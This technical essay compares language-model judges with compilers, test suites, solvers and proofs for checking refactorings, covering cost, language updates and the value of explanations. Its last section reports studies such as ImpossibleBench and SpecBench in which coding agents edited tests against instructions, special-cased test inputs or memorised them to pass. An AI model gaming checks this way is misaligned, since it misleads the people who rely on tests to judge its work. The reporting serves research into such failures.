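Checking all 226 refactorings with GPT-5.4 cost $0.79, or about 0.35 cents each. Checking 50 correct refactorings with reasoning switched on cost $0.72, or 1.44 cents each. At those rates, 100,000 transformations would cost about $350 without reasoning and $1,440 with it.

Most of the difference between the two bills comes from the text the model generates. GPT-5.4 wrote about 120 tokens per case without reasoning, and used about 600 more for reasoning when it was turned on. If the programs in the two experiments were about equally long, the bills imply prices of roughly $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

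GPT-OSS-20B is cheaper but slower. Gheyi and colleagues estimate that it costs about €137 for 100,000 transformations, based on renting a Mac mini at €0.22 an hour. The rate appears to be for a less powerful Mac mini than the one they used, so the real figure is probably higher. Gemma 4 31B, which was more accurate than GPT-5.4 on these bugs, would cost about €680 at the same rate and take four months on one machine.

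All these prices are for programs of about 11 lines, and they rise quickly with program size. At ten tokens a line, two versions of a 1,000-line program contain about 20,000 tokens. Reading them would cost about 5 cents, or $5,000 for 100,000 transformations. An agent that explores the project costs even more. When Claude Code fixed bugs without running tests, it read about 52,000 tokens and wrote 17,000 per bug. At GPT-5.4's prices, that comes to 39 cents per bug, or $39,000 for 100,000 bugs. This is only a rough guide, because judging a patch may take less work than writing one.

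Showing the model only the changed lines keeps the input short. But if GPT-5.4 answered "unknown" as often as it did on the 44 diffs, about 41,000 of 100,000 transformations would still need another check.

Repeating each check multiplies the cost and may barely improve the results. A majority vote over three runs raised GPT-5.4's score on the 226 bugs from 93.8% to 94.7%, and two more runs did not raise it further. For GPT-OSS-20B, a vote over three runs scored slightly lower than the first run alone.

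Human review can cost far more than the model. Suppose that 1% of the 100,000 transformations are faulty and that dismissing a false alarm takes a developer ten minutes, at $60 an hour. GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate of 4% would then produce 3,960 false alarms, which would cost $39,600 to review, about 27 times the price of the checks with reasoning. Because that rate is uncertain, the review could plausibly cost from $10,000 to $130,000. GPT-OSS-20B's rate of 14% would produce 13,860 false alarms, which would cost $138,600 to review. GPT-5.4's checks cost about $1,300 more than GPT-OSS-20B's, but its total cost is lower if reviewing a false alarm costs more than about 13 cents.

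Executable checks vary just as widely in cost. Running javac for 28 hours on the rented Mac mini would cost about €6. A ten-minute test suite, run once for each transformation, would take nearly 17,000 hours and cost about €3,700, more than twice the price of GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

Set-up can change the comparison again. If the 100,000 transformations all belong to one project, they need only one test environment. If they come from 1,000 projects and each environment takes an engineer two hours, set-up alone costs $120,000, or $120 per project. GPT-5.4 costs about 41 cents per transformation, including the review of false alarms. If the ten-minute suite raises no false alarms, it becomes cheaper overall than GPT-5.4 after roughly 300 transformations in a project. Without the cost of review, the suite would never become cheaper, because each run costs more than GPT-5.4's 1.4 cents. This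 compares only the costs, since passing a test suite and getting a "yes" from a model do not give the same assurance.

Gheyi and colleagues describe conventional analysis as "often computationally expensive", but they also call compilers and tools such as SafeRefactor "fast, and inexpensive when applicable". Both descriptions can be right, because an executable check is fast and cheap if the project already builds and the tests are short. The researchers also describe models as "relatively lightweight". That fits GPT-5.4 processing a few dozen lines on OpenAI's servers, but not Gemma, which took almost two minutes on an 11-line program, or any judge whose false alarms take up thousands of hours of developers' time.

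### How falling prices change the comparison

Model prices will go out of date fastest. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year on average. The rate is 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches the score and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Gheyi and colleagues ran their experiments in April 2026, so by April 2027 the $1,440 check would cost about $110 at the average rate, or about $310 at the 4.7-fold rate.

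The benchmarks behind this estimate cover mathematics, science and games, so the price of judging code may fall at a different rate. Estimates also vary widely between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

Cheaper models hardly affect the cost of review. In the example with reasoning, the checks and the false alarms together cost about $41,000. A 13-fold fall in the price of the checks would cut this total by about 3%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would nearly halve it. Teams may therefore do better to spend the savings on a stronger model or longer reasoning, if either reduces false alarms. The cost of building test environments also depends mostly on people's time, but could fall if AI agents learn to do that work reliably.

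## Which copes better when programming languages change?

Java gets a new version every six months and Rust every six weeks, and a validator that falls behind can misjudge code that uses the new features. Gheyi and colleagues suggest that models "may be more adaptable with respect to language evolution" than conventional tools. Models need less work to move to another language, but they are less accurate on features newer than their training data, a problem that a language's own compiler does not have. Giving models the documentation only partly helps.

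### Five programs too new for SafeRefactor

The main evidence for the suggestion is that SafeRefactor gave no verdict on five faulty refactorings out of 226. The tool needs Java 8, released in 2014, but some of the programs use later features, such as `var` (2018), which lets the compiler infer a variable's type, or `switch` expressions with `yield` (2020).

A made-up example shows what goes wrong. A developer applies Introduce Constant, which turns an expression into a named constant, to `x + 1`:

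```java
// Before
class A {
    int m() {
        var x = 5;
        return x + 1;
    }
}

// After
class A {
    private static final int C = x + 1;   // x does not exist here
    int m() {
        var x = 5;
        return C;
    }
}
```

Java 21's compiler accepts the old version and rejects the new one, so the refactoring must have caused the error. Java 8's compiler rejects both, because it treats `var` as the name of a missing class. In all five cases, SafeRefactor reported that neither version compiled and attributed the error to the original program.

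SafeRefactor missed the five errors because of its environment, not its method. With a current compiler, its first step would have caught them all. To find behaviour changes in such programs, it would also need a test generator that supports newer versions of Java.

The five cases are weak evidence of how well models adapt. Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right, but the language features involved had been in use for about five years or more when the researchers ran the models in April 2026, so Gemini had probably seen plenty of code that used them. GPT-OSS-20B got one of the five, an Introduce Constant case, wrong in every run.

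A language's own compiler can hardly fall behind, because its developers have to implement a new feature there before anyone can use it. Tests have the same advantage if they run on the current Java runtime or Python interpreter. A team that has to stay on an older version can install the matching compiler. But a third-party analyser supports a new feature only after someone, often a small research group, has added it by hand.

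### Moving to another language

Refactoring detectors show how much work it takes to support a second language. These tools compare two versions of a program and name the refactorings a developer applied, but do not check whether those refactorings are correct. RefactoringMiner, one of the best known, began with hand-written rules for Java. *ActRef* (2025) explains that such detectors benefit from Java's declared types and do not work directly on Python, where declaring types is optional. Researchers therefore adapted RefactoringMiner to Python, and Atwi, Lin and colleagues presented a separate Python detector in *PYREF*.

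Simões, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *RefModel*, replaced the rules with a one-sentence definition of each refactoring. Pull Up Method, for example, moves a method from a child class to its parent class. A language model receives these definitions with the changed code and lists the refactorings it recognises. The definitions also needed some maintenance. The researchers rewrote those of Move Method, Pull Up Method and Push Down Method because the first versions were too vague about class hierarchies, but rewriting a sentence is still far less work than reprogramming an analysis.

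They tested RefModel on 44 refactorings in real Java projects, and then on ten in Python and ten in Go:

| Detector | Java refactorings found (of 44) | Python and Go refactorings found (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| RefModel with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 18 |
| RefModel with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 20 |
| RefactoringMiner | 39 | not tested |
| RefModel with Phi-4 | 34 | 16 |

The models did about as well in the new languages as in Java, with no new rules. However, the sample had only ten refactorings per language, and each change contained a single refactoring, which makes it easier to recognise.

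A second study had less success with Python. Liu, Suwanachote and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Language Transfer for Refactoring Detection with Large Language Models*, measured an average F1 score of 0.430 when the prompt contained no examples, 0.501 with examples in Java and 0.506 with examples in Python. Java examples helped almost as much as Python ones, which suggests that the models mainly needed examples of what counts as a refactoring. But an F1 score of 0.5 is low, equivalent to finding half the refactorings and being wrong in half of the reports.

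Model judges can also move from Java to Python. Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, gave GPT-OSS-20B the diffs of 217 refactorings by Rope, a Python refactoring tool. By following up the rejections, they found 13 distinct bugs, and developers accepted 12 of the reports. This is a simplified version of one of them:

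```python
class Word(str):
    pass

class WordList(list):
    def append(self, item):
        super().append(Word(item))

    def extend(self, items):
        for item in items:
            self.append(item)

words = WordList()
words.extend(["hello", "world"])
```

A developer asks Rope to inline `extend`, which should replace the call on the last line with the loop. Rope deletes the method but leaves the call in place. The call now runs the `extend` of Python's built-in list without crashing, but this bypasses the custom `append`, so the list contains plain strings instead of `Word` objects.

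The judge needed very little adaptation, and its prompt still mentions Java concepts such as checked exceptions and `hashCode`. According to one Python developer, who saw only the diffs the judge saw, it caught most of the faulty changes but also raised false alarms.

Oliveira and colleagues argue that earlier techniques do not directly address how Python chooses methods at run time. But Java also lets a subclass override an inherited method, and generated tests can expose this kind of fault there. In Python, a test that checks the type of the list's elements would expose it. SafeRefactor handles only Java, so using the model saved Oliveira and colleagues from needing an equivalent tool built for Python.

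### Keeping a formal description up to date

Proof-based validators need the most upkeep, because somebody has to define every instruction mathematically. Liao and colleagues built their validator for LLVM optimisations on Lean-MLIR, an existing description of compiler languages in Lean. It covered only a simplified part of LLVM, so they had to extend it in three ways before they could check real optimisations:

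- **Undefined behaviour and preconditions.** They added operations that make a program's behaviour completely undefined, such as division by zero, and conditions under which an optimisation applies.
- **Missing instructions.** These included `ctpop`, `cttz` and `ctlz`, which count the ones, the trailing zeros and the leading zeros in a binary number.
- **More general programs.** They added support for several unknown number widths in one optimisation and for code with branches.

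Even a small instruction takes care to define. `cttz` returns 3 for the number 8, which is 1000 in binary, but for zero it returns either the width of the number or poison, depending on a setting in the instruction. A definition that left out poison could make a correct optimisation look faulty.

The description still lacks memory operations and floating-point arithmetic, and the validator handles only a narrow class of loops. A change to the language can also reduce the work. LLVM used to rely on a value called `undef`, which made proofs difficult because it could stand for a different number each time the program used it. LLVM's developers have deprecated it, so Liao and colleagues left it out.

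If an instruction is missing from the description, the validator cannot check code that uses it, and the user finds out at once. An outdated definition is more dangerous. If LLVM's developers change what an instruction does, Lean will still accept proofs based on the old meaning, and those proofs may no longer apply to the real compiler. LLVM's manual does change, for example after the work on Alive2.

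### Features newer than the training data

A language model also needs updating, but only its developer can retrain it. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RustEvo^2*, measured how much accuracy models lose on features that appeared after their training data ends. They collected 588 changes to Rust's standard library and 15 other popular libraries, and had models write a short function that depends on each change. Tests then checked the functions. The table gives the average share of tasks that five models solved, with and without a description of the change in the prompt:

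| When the change came out | No description | With description |
|---|---|---|
| July to October 2023, before the models' training data ended | 56.1% | 70.9% |
| September 2024 to January 2025, after it ended | 32.5% | 41.4% |

The description helped less with the newer changes. Even with the description, the models did worse on the newer changes than they did on the older ones without it. Part of the gap may come from the tasks, because the two groups use different features. In a separate experiment, adding documentation search results to the prompt raised the average on newer features from 34.9% to 48.4%.

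The kind of change also mattered. Given a description of the change, ten models solved 65.8% of the tasks about features that had just become officially supported, but only 38.0% of those where a function's behaviour had changed but its signature had not. Such changes are also the hardest for a validator, because the code that calls the function looks the same and still compiles. A validator can detect the difference only by running the code or using information about the change.

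Models also confuse versions that they have seen in training. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 tasks that each require a particular version of a Python library. Most of the models tested should already have known these versions. In one task, GPT-4o-mini had to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn, but it used the argument `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

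The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, the software searched a collection of documentation and added the closest matches to the prompt. In the other, a model that had failed a task saw the error from a test and tried again. A separate set of tests decided the score:

| Model | No help | Documentation | Error from a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
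| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

Running the code helped more than reading the prepared documentation, although the comparison slightly favours running the code because it came with a second attempt. Web search helped even less than the documentation. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 45.1% of the tasks on its own and between 44.1% and 46.5% as an agent with one of three search tools.

Both benchmarks test how well models write code, so they are only indirect evidence about judges. Judging may be easier because the new function is already in the code, but the judge must still interpret it correctly for the version concerned. The models tested are also old. Newer ones are stronger, and their training data probably covers all these versions. But Rust has eight or nine releases a year, so any model will soon encounter features that were not in its training data.

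### Rarely used languages

According to *Cross-Lingual Transfer in Programming Languages*, Rust, Swift and COBOL, which many older business systems use, have too little public code to train models well. The study covers up to 41 languages and five tasks, including finding errors and recognising pieces of code that do the same thing. Models that had learned a task from examples in a more common language did significantly better than models without any examples. This is encouraging for teams that use a rare language, but they would still need their own test cases to find out how accurate a judge is.

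Third-party tools are often scarce for rare languages too. But a language that people use has a compiler or an interpreter, so a team can at least build and run both versions of a program. The extreme case is a company's in-house language, which a general model has probably not been trained on. The model then has to rely on whatever manual and examples fit into the prompt.

### What happens when a validator is out of date

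An outdated tool often stops with an error, while an outdated model may confidently apply the old rules. Suppose a refactoring moves a static method into an inner class:

```java
class Outer {
    class Inner {
        static int twice(int x) { return 2 * x; }
    }
}
```

Java has allowed static methods in inner classes since version 16, released in 2021. Java 8's compiler rejects them with a message that points to the line, and a developer who suspects the compiler is too old can try a newer one. A model that has mostly seen older code might also reject a transformation that adds such a method, and explain that inner classes cannot have static methods. That was true for many years, so the explanation sounds authoritative, and nothing in it shows that the rule is out of date.

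Executable checks can also give a wrong result without any error message if they run on the wrong version of the language. Suppose a developer shortens `new FileReader(file, UTF_8)` to `new FileReader(file)`. Since Java 18, the default has been UTF-8, a standard way of storing text, so the two calls normally do the same thing. In earlier versions, the default depended on the computer's settings, and the shorter call could garble accented letters. If the tests run on Java 18 but customers use Java 17, every test may pass even though the change is faulty.

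To account for language changes, tests need to be run on the version that customers use. A model judge's prompt also needs to state the version, but the prompt that Gheyi and colleagues used for their 226 refactorings does not mention one.

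## Does a model's explanation add anything to a failing test?

A failing test shows that a transformation changed a program's behaviour, but not why. A model's explanation can give the reason, which helps a developer repair the code and recognise the same fault elsewhere. But a wrong explanation can sound as good as a correct one. The few studies with human participants show that people like explanations, but offer much weaker evidence that explanations improve their decisions.

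### What the developer receives

| Output | Is there a fault? | Where is it? | Why does it arise? | How to check the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler error | Yes, if the old version compiles | Usually near the line in the message | Names the broken rule, often tersely | Compile again |
| Failing test | Yes, for that input | Gives the wrong result or the line that crashed | Not stated | Run the test on both versions |
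| Solver's counterexample | Yes, if the input can really occur | Gives an input and often the two results | Not stated | Run both versions on that input |
| Checked proof | No, within its assumptions | Not applicable | Gives every step, but few people can read them | Rerun the kernel and read the theorem |
| Model's prose | Perhaps | Often names a line or method | Gives a reason, which may be false | Follow the argument or test its claims |

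A solver's counterexample needs the extra condition because solvers sometimes return incomplete counterexamples. *ExVerus* (2026), on a Rust verifier, warns that some of these do not match any real run of the program.

A model's explanation can suggest why a test fails. For the Push Down Method fault in Eclipse, a test gives 20 instead of 10. Gheyi and colleagues reproduce GPT-5.4's explanation that the move changed what `super` refers to. A developer can confirm this by checking which class now contains the call.

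### A crash that needs a reason

A reason matters more when the failure itself is puzzling, as in the fault that IntelliJ's Extract Method command introduced. In this simplified version, `print` stands for Java's longer printing command:

```java
// Before
void m() {
    Object[] x = new Object[0];    // an empty array
    boolean c = false;
    if (c) {
        print(x[0]);
    } else {
        print("ok");
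    }
}

// After
void m() {
    Object[] x = new Object[0];
    boolean c = false;
    g(c, x[0]);                    // crashes here
}

void g(boolean c, Object item) {
    if (c) {
        print(item);
    } else {
        print("ok");
    }
}
```

The developer had switched on an option called "Fold parameters". Without it, the new method would receive the array `x`. With it, IntelliJ notices that the selected code uses `x` only to read `x[0]`, and passes that element instead. JetBrains' *Extract Method Refactoring Improved in IntelliJ IDEA 14.1* illustrates the option with this line:

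```java
if (args[i] != null) System.out.println(args[i]);
```

Folding is safe here because the condition always reads `args[i]`. In the faulty example, only one branch reads `x[0]`, and the program never takes that branch.

A test on the new version stops with an exception at the call `g(c, x[0])` because index 0 is out of bounds. But the old version also contained `x[0]`, and the body of `g` looks just like the original code. The exception doesn't include the reason for the failure, which is that Java evaluates `x[0]` before it enters `g`, so the check on `c` comes too late.

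According to Gheyi and colleagues, even experienced IntelliJ developers could not understand the change of behaviour from the first bug report. This suggests that a clear explanation adds something to a failing test. But this is one anecdote, and the bug report was itself a written description, so a poor explanation may not help.

The reason also covers more cases than the test does. Whenever a tool moves an expression into an argument list, the expression may run at a different time or a different number of times. JetBrains' *IntelliJ IDEA 2026.1 Help* warns of such an effect in a related command, Extract Parameter. In its example, a loop goes through a list and adds up a field of each item:

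```java
// Before
sum += ((AClass) it.next()).method();

// After
sum += ((AClass) it.next()).method(((AClass) it.next()).field);
```

The new version takes two items from the list on each pass instead of one. For a list of two items whose fields are 1 and 2, the sum is 2 instead of 3. A test for the `x[0]` crash would not detect this fault, but a developer who understood the crash might think to look for it.

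### A fluent account of the wrong rule

NetBeans replaced a variable with its value and produced `(flag ? 1 : 2).byteValue()`, which does not compile because a plain `int` has no methods. GPT-5.4 accepted the change and GPT-OSS-20B rejected it. Both explanations mentioned boxing, Java's automatic conversion of a plain number into an object.

GPT-5.4's explanation was that boxing makes the new expression an `Integer`. It also included the correct point that the old code used the variable for nothing else. GPT-OSS-20B's explanation was that boxing happened only in the old version, which stored the number in an `Integer` variable.

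Only the second explanation is right, but a reader who is unsure when Java boxes a number could easily believe either. Asking the models again would not have helped, since each gave the same verdict in all five runs.

Compiling the code is enough to show that it is invalid. The Java compiler's error message, "int cannot be dereferenced", is accurate but does not explain why the same expression was acceptable before. GPT-OSS-20B's explanation includes that reason and a suggested repair, `Integer.valueOf(flag ? 1 : 2).byteValue()`. Gheyi and colleagues (2025) counted a right verdict with a wrong explanation as an error because developers need a correct reason to diagnose a fault.

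### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a design study, participants complained that AI agents present every part of a change as equally certain and do not say why they chose a solution. But researchers have more often assumed that explanations help than tested whether they do. Simões and colleagues write that explanations "can improve developer understanding", but their results concern how accurately models recognise refactorings. *Enhancing Code Quality with Generative AI* (2025) proposes plain-language explanations of warnings from code analysers and reports promising early results, but leaves a full user study for later.

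Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026), in *Beyond the Traceback*, tested explanations of error messages on 103 people with some experience of Python. Each participant had three attempts to fix one of four short programs. Some saw Python's own error message, while others saw a short, practical rewrite or a longer one with more background. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote both. The researchers divided the participants by skill, using a quiz and their years of experience. The published percentages imply these numbers of successful fixes:

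| Message | Less skilled participants | More skilled participants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's own | 6 of 13 | 15 of 22 | 60% |
| Short rewrite | 7 of 13 | 18 of 22 | 71% |
| Longer rewrite | 5 of 12 | 19 of 21 | 73% |

Participants rated the short rewrites as clearer and less demanding than Python's messages. The rewrites did not produce a statistically significant improvement in the number of fixes or the time they took, but the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. For both rewrites combined, the true effect on fixes could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 31.

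Explanations may help most when a tool's own message is misleading. For one of the four programs, Python's message pointed to the wrong line, while the rewrites gave the right one. Three of the nine participants who saw Python's message fixed this program, compared with 11 of the 17 who saw a rewrite. These numbers are too small to be conclusive.

In that experiment, every program really was faulty, so an explanation could not persuade anyone to accept bad code. Code review carries that risk. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, showed 34 participants nine proposed changes to a Python project. For each change, GPT-4o recommended acceptance or rejection, and participants then made their own decision. The amount of explanation varied:

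| What participants saw | Trust in the AI (out of 5) | Decisions that agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| The same, plus notes on particular pieces of code | 3.99 | 77% |

The amount of explanation had a moderate to large effect on trust (partial eta squared of 0.2), though only the difference between the fullest explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. For agreement, the only significant difference was between giving reasons and giving no explanation. A software error paired some code changes with some levels of explanation more often than with others, which could account for part of these differences.

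The AI's recommendation always matched the project maintainers' decision, so agreeing with it always counted as correct. Under those conditions, reasons seem to have improved decisions. But if reasons are just as persuasive when the recommendation is wrong, they would make decisions worse in those cases. The experiment included no wrong recommendations, so it cannot show which effect would be larger in practice.

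Fuller explanations may give people more to question. One participant accepted a change that the AI had recommended rejecting, and wrote, "The argumentation seems plausible to me, but the final decision contradicts it". A reviewer should read this critically, although here it led the participant to a different decision from the maintainers'.

Some evidence suggests that plausible but wrong help can harm debugging. *Show Me Why It's Correct* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Eladawy and colleagues in which developers given a patch that looked right but was wrong had a 65% lower success rate than developers who debugged without a patch. The misleading help was code rather than prose, so the figure does not measure the effect of a false explanation.

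### Showing the cause without prose

A record of a program's execution can also explain a failure. Wang and colleagues built iFix, which runs the faulty program and several candidate patches and shows their runtime values side by side. Their main example is a fault in Apache Commons Math, a Java library, for which a repair tool generated 33 patches that passed every test.

The faulty code multiplies 2,250,000 by 3,001 while calculating a variance. The result, about 6.75 billion, is too large for a 32-bit integer and wraps round to a negative number. The program then takes the square root of the variance and gets `NaN`, Java's value for an undefined result. In iFix, the developer sees a negative variance in the faulty program and positive ones in the patched versions. Tracing the negative value back leads to the overflow and so to the correct patch, which stores the first factor as a `double`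 instead of an `int`.

In an experiment with 28 developers, iFix reduced the time spent on each task by 36% compared with inspecting patches by hand, and by 33% compared with an earlier tool that filters patches by asking questions. It also raised the success rate by 40% and 8% respectively. The experiment did not include explanations by a language model, so it does not show whether recorded values help more than prose, although anyone who doubts the values can check them by running the program again.

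### Explaining a tool's counterexample

A model can also explain a failure that a tool has already found. The explanation then does not have to establish that there is a fault, and a developer can compare it with the tool's output. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) mentions earlier methods that used diagrams or fixed templates to explain failures.

In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) tested a language model's explanations of failures in chip designs. When a design can break one of its rules, their verification tool lists signal values for each clock cycle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote short explanations of eight such lists. With the first prompt, it named the right signals in all eight, but the right cycle in only four and the right kind of failure in five. Three explanations were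 right in every respect.

A typical mistake was to report the cycle when the signals first diverged instead of the later cycle when the design broke the rule. The researchers then added the failing cycle to the prompt and described the kinds of failure more clearly. All six explanations tested with this prompt were right, and so were the other two after the researchers added hints. However, these were the same counterexamples as before, and the new prompt gave away one of the answers. The experiment also did not test whether the explanations helped engineers.

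Software can check some details in an explanation. In an example from *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026), a model described the result of a check on a financial system. It wrote `CounterPartyExposure` where the tool's output had `CounterpartyExposure`, and a program that compares names exactly flagged the error. The same comparison would also catch an invented name, but an explanation can use all the right names and still give the wrong cause.

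A counterexample can be more useful than a general description of the error, at least when it is given to another model. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) asked a model what a medical device must do in various situations and used a solver to check its answers. Giving the model a concrete counterexample raised the repair rate by 18.5 percentage points compared with naming the requirements that its answer violated.

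### When an explanation is evidence

A model's explanation for rejecting a transformation is easiest to verify when it includes an input or a test. The developer can run this on both versions of the program, and a relevant difference in the results confirms the fault even if the rest of the explanation is wrong. If the results don't differ, the model may still be right about the fault but have chosen an input or test that doesn't expose it.

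An explanation for accepting a transformation is harder to verify because it has to hold for every input. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, describe the same difficulty with dismissing warnings about possible bugs. Their example, simplified here, comes from an Android audio driver:

```c
int items[16];

if (value[0] > 16)         // value[0] is a 64-bit number
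    return -EINVAL;
int n = value[0];          // n has only 32 bits
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = value[i];
```

An attacker can make the loop write past the end of the array by setting `value[0]` to −4,294,967,279. This is less than 16, so it passes the first check, but only its lowest 32 bits fit into `n`, which becomes 17. The natural explanation, that the first check keeps `n` at 16 or below and so the loop stays inside the array, is therefore wrong. Both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had missed this bug.

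Such mistakes were common when a model made the final decision. Li and colleagues tested several filters of this kind on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5, the filters dismissed between 11 and 18 of the real bugs.

An explanation that argues for acceptance is therefore evidence only to the extent that someone has checked each step, as a proof assistant does with a formal proof. Until then, it only helps a reviewer decide where to look. In the driver, the explanation depends entirely on the check against 16, so a reviewer should work out which values can pass that check. This includes looking up the type of `value[0]`, which is defined in another file.

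## What happens when the change was written by an AI trained to pass the check?

A validator can be accurate on ordinary changes and still accept many faulty ones from an AI author. The faulty refactorings in the accuracy comparison came from bugs in editors and had not been selected for being hard to detect. Developers of coding agents often unintentionally select for faults that validators miss. They have an agent write many patches and keep the one with the highest score, or train it to write more patches like those that scored well. Either way, a wrong patch that the validator overrates is more likely to be kept or reinforced than one it scores correctly.

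### Choosing the best of many

Suppose that half of an agent's patches are correct and that a judge scores each patch from 0 to 10. Every correct patch gets 9. Of the wrong patches, 95% get 4, but the other 5% get 10 because they have some feature that the judge overrates. If a developer accepts every patch that scores at least 9, the judge's scores lead to the right decision on 97.5% of patches.

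Now the developer asks for *n* patches and keeps the one with the highest score. It is correct if no patch gets 10 and at least one gets 9, which has probability

0.975ⁿ − 0.475ⁿ.

| Patches to choose from | Chance that the chosen patch is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 16 | 67% |
| 100 | 8% |

A few extra patches help because at least one of them is probably correct. Beyond about five, the result gets worse because the set is increasingly likely to include a patch that the judge overrates, and the judge always picks that one. The judge's accuracy on a single patch is the same in every row.

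Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, saw a similar decline. They trained language models to score agents' attempts at fixing bugs and choose the best of up to 32. As the number of attempts grew, models trained on more than 20,000 examples generally chose better, but some trained on fewer than 5,000 chose worse. The researchers attribute this to larger pools containing more unfamiliar attempts, since a single wrong attempt with too high a score can make the model choose wrongly.

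Training repeatedly pushes an agent towards whatever a judge scores highly, so checking how well the judge picks patches is not enough to show that it is safe to train on. Shum and colleagues compared two judges that were almost equally good at choosing patches, raising the share of solved bugs by 4.7% and 4.5%. An agent trained on the first judge's scores improved steadily, but training on the second's collapsed. The first judge was better at scoring correct attempts above wrong ones across the whole range, and its scores matched the true chance of success more closely. In a later comparison, an agent trained with a poorly calibrated judge solved 12.0% of the tasks in one benchmark, compared with 20.4% for a well-calibrated judge and 20.0% for tests.

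### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Most measurements of faulty AI patches use SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports and feature requests in real Python projects. An agent receives a report or request and the project's code, and its patch counts as a success if it passes tests that the developers wrote for their own fix. The agent is not supposed to see those tests, so a wrong patch that passes is often just an incomplete fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers have checked.

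One task asked for a change to how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program:

```python
# Developers' fix
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(password)

# Agent's patch
env['PGPASSWORD'] = password
```

The second version fails if the password is a number, because these settings must be text. The original test used only the password "secret", and 25 patches with this flaw passed. Yu, Cao and colleagues (*SWE-ABS*, 2026) found the flaw by adding a test with a non-text password. The request, as they summarise it, does not mention such passwords, so a lenient reviewer might still accept the patch.

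Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong depend on how thoroughly researchers check them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all the projects' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, and found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Many of these differences were harmless or debatable. The researchers inspected 77 patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong, from which they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

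In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also used a language model to write extra tests, at $1.60 per task. They found gaps in the tests for 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks (15.7%) were wrong. This rate does not apply to the other 474 tasks, where they found no gaps.

SWE-ABS used software to write tests for the code around each fix, then to create plausible but wrong patches and add tests that reject them. Of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, the new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the same patches, about 1%. Under the SWE-ABS tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 of the rejections to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

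Human reviewers reject even more, but partly for other reasons. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches, even after the results were adjusted because they accepted only 68% of the original human fixes. Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but did not meet the project's style standards.

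### Special-casing the tests

An agent that can see the tests may special-case them by writing code that gives the expected answers for the test inputs but doesn't solve the general problem. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents take such shortcuts. The tests were altered to contradict the written task, and agents were told to follow the task and to stop and report any faulty test. Because a correct solution fails the altered tests, an agent can pass them only by violating these instructions.

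OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short contest problems with one wrong expected result. None of these tasks can be passed honestly, so the rates do not estimate how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests, although the instructions forbade it, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of shortcuts.

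The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models passed. GPT-5 passed 92% of contest problems with contradictory tests under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On the SWE-bench version, giving GPT-5 an explicit option to hand the task to a human reduced its pass rate from 54% to 9%. The same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied larger programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. In each of 30 tasks, agents could see tests of individual features but not tests that combined those features. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The gap tended to be larger for larger programs, and longer searches did not reliably close it. The researchers call the whole gap "reward hacking",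 which is too broad because honest mistakes in combining features also contribute to it. But some cases were clearly deliberate, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

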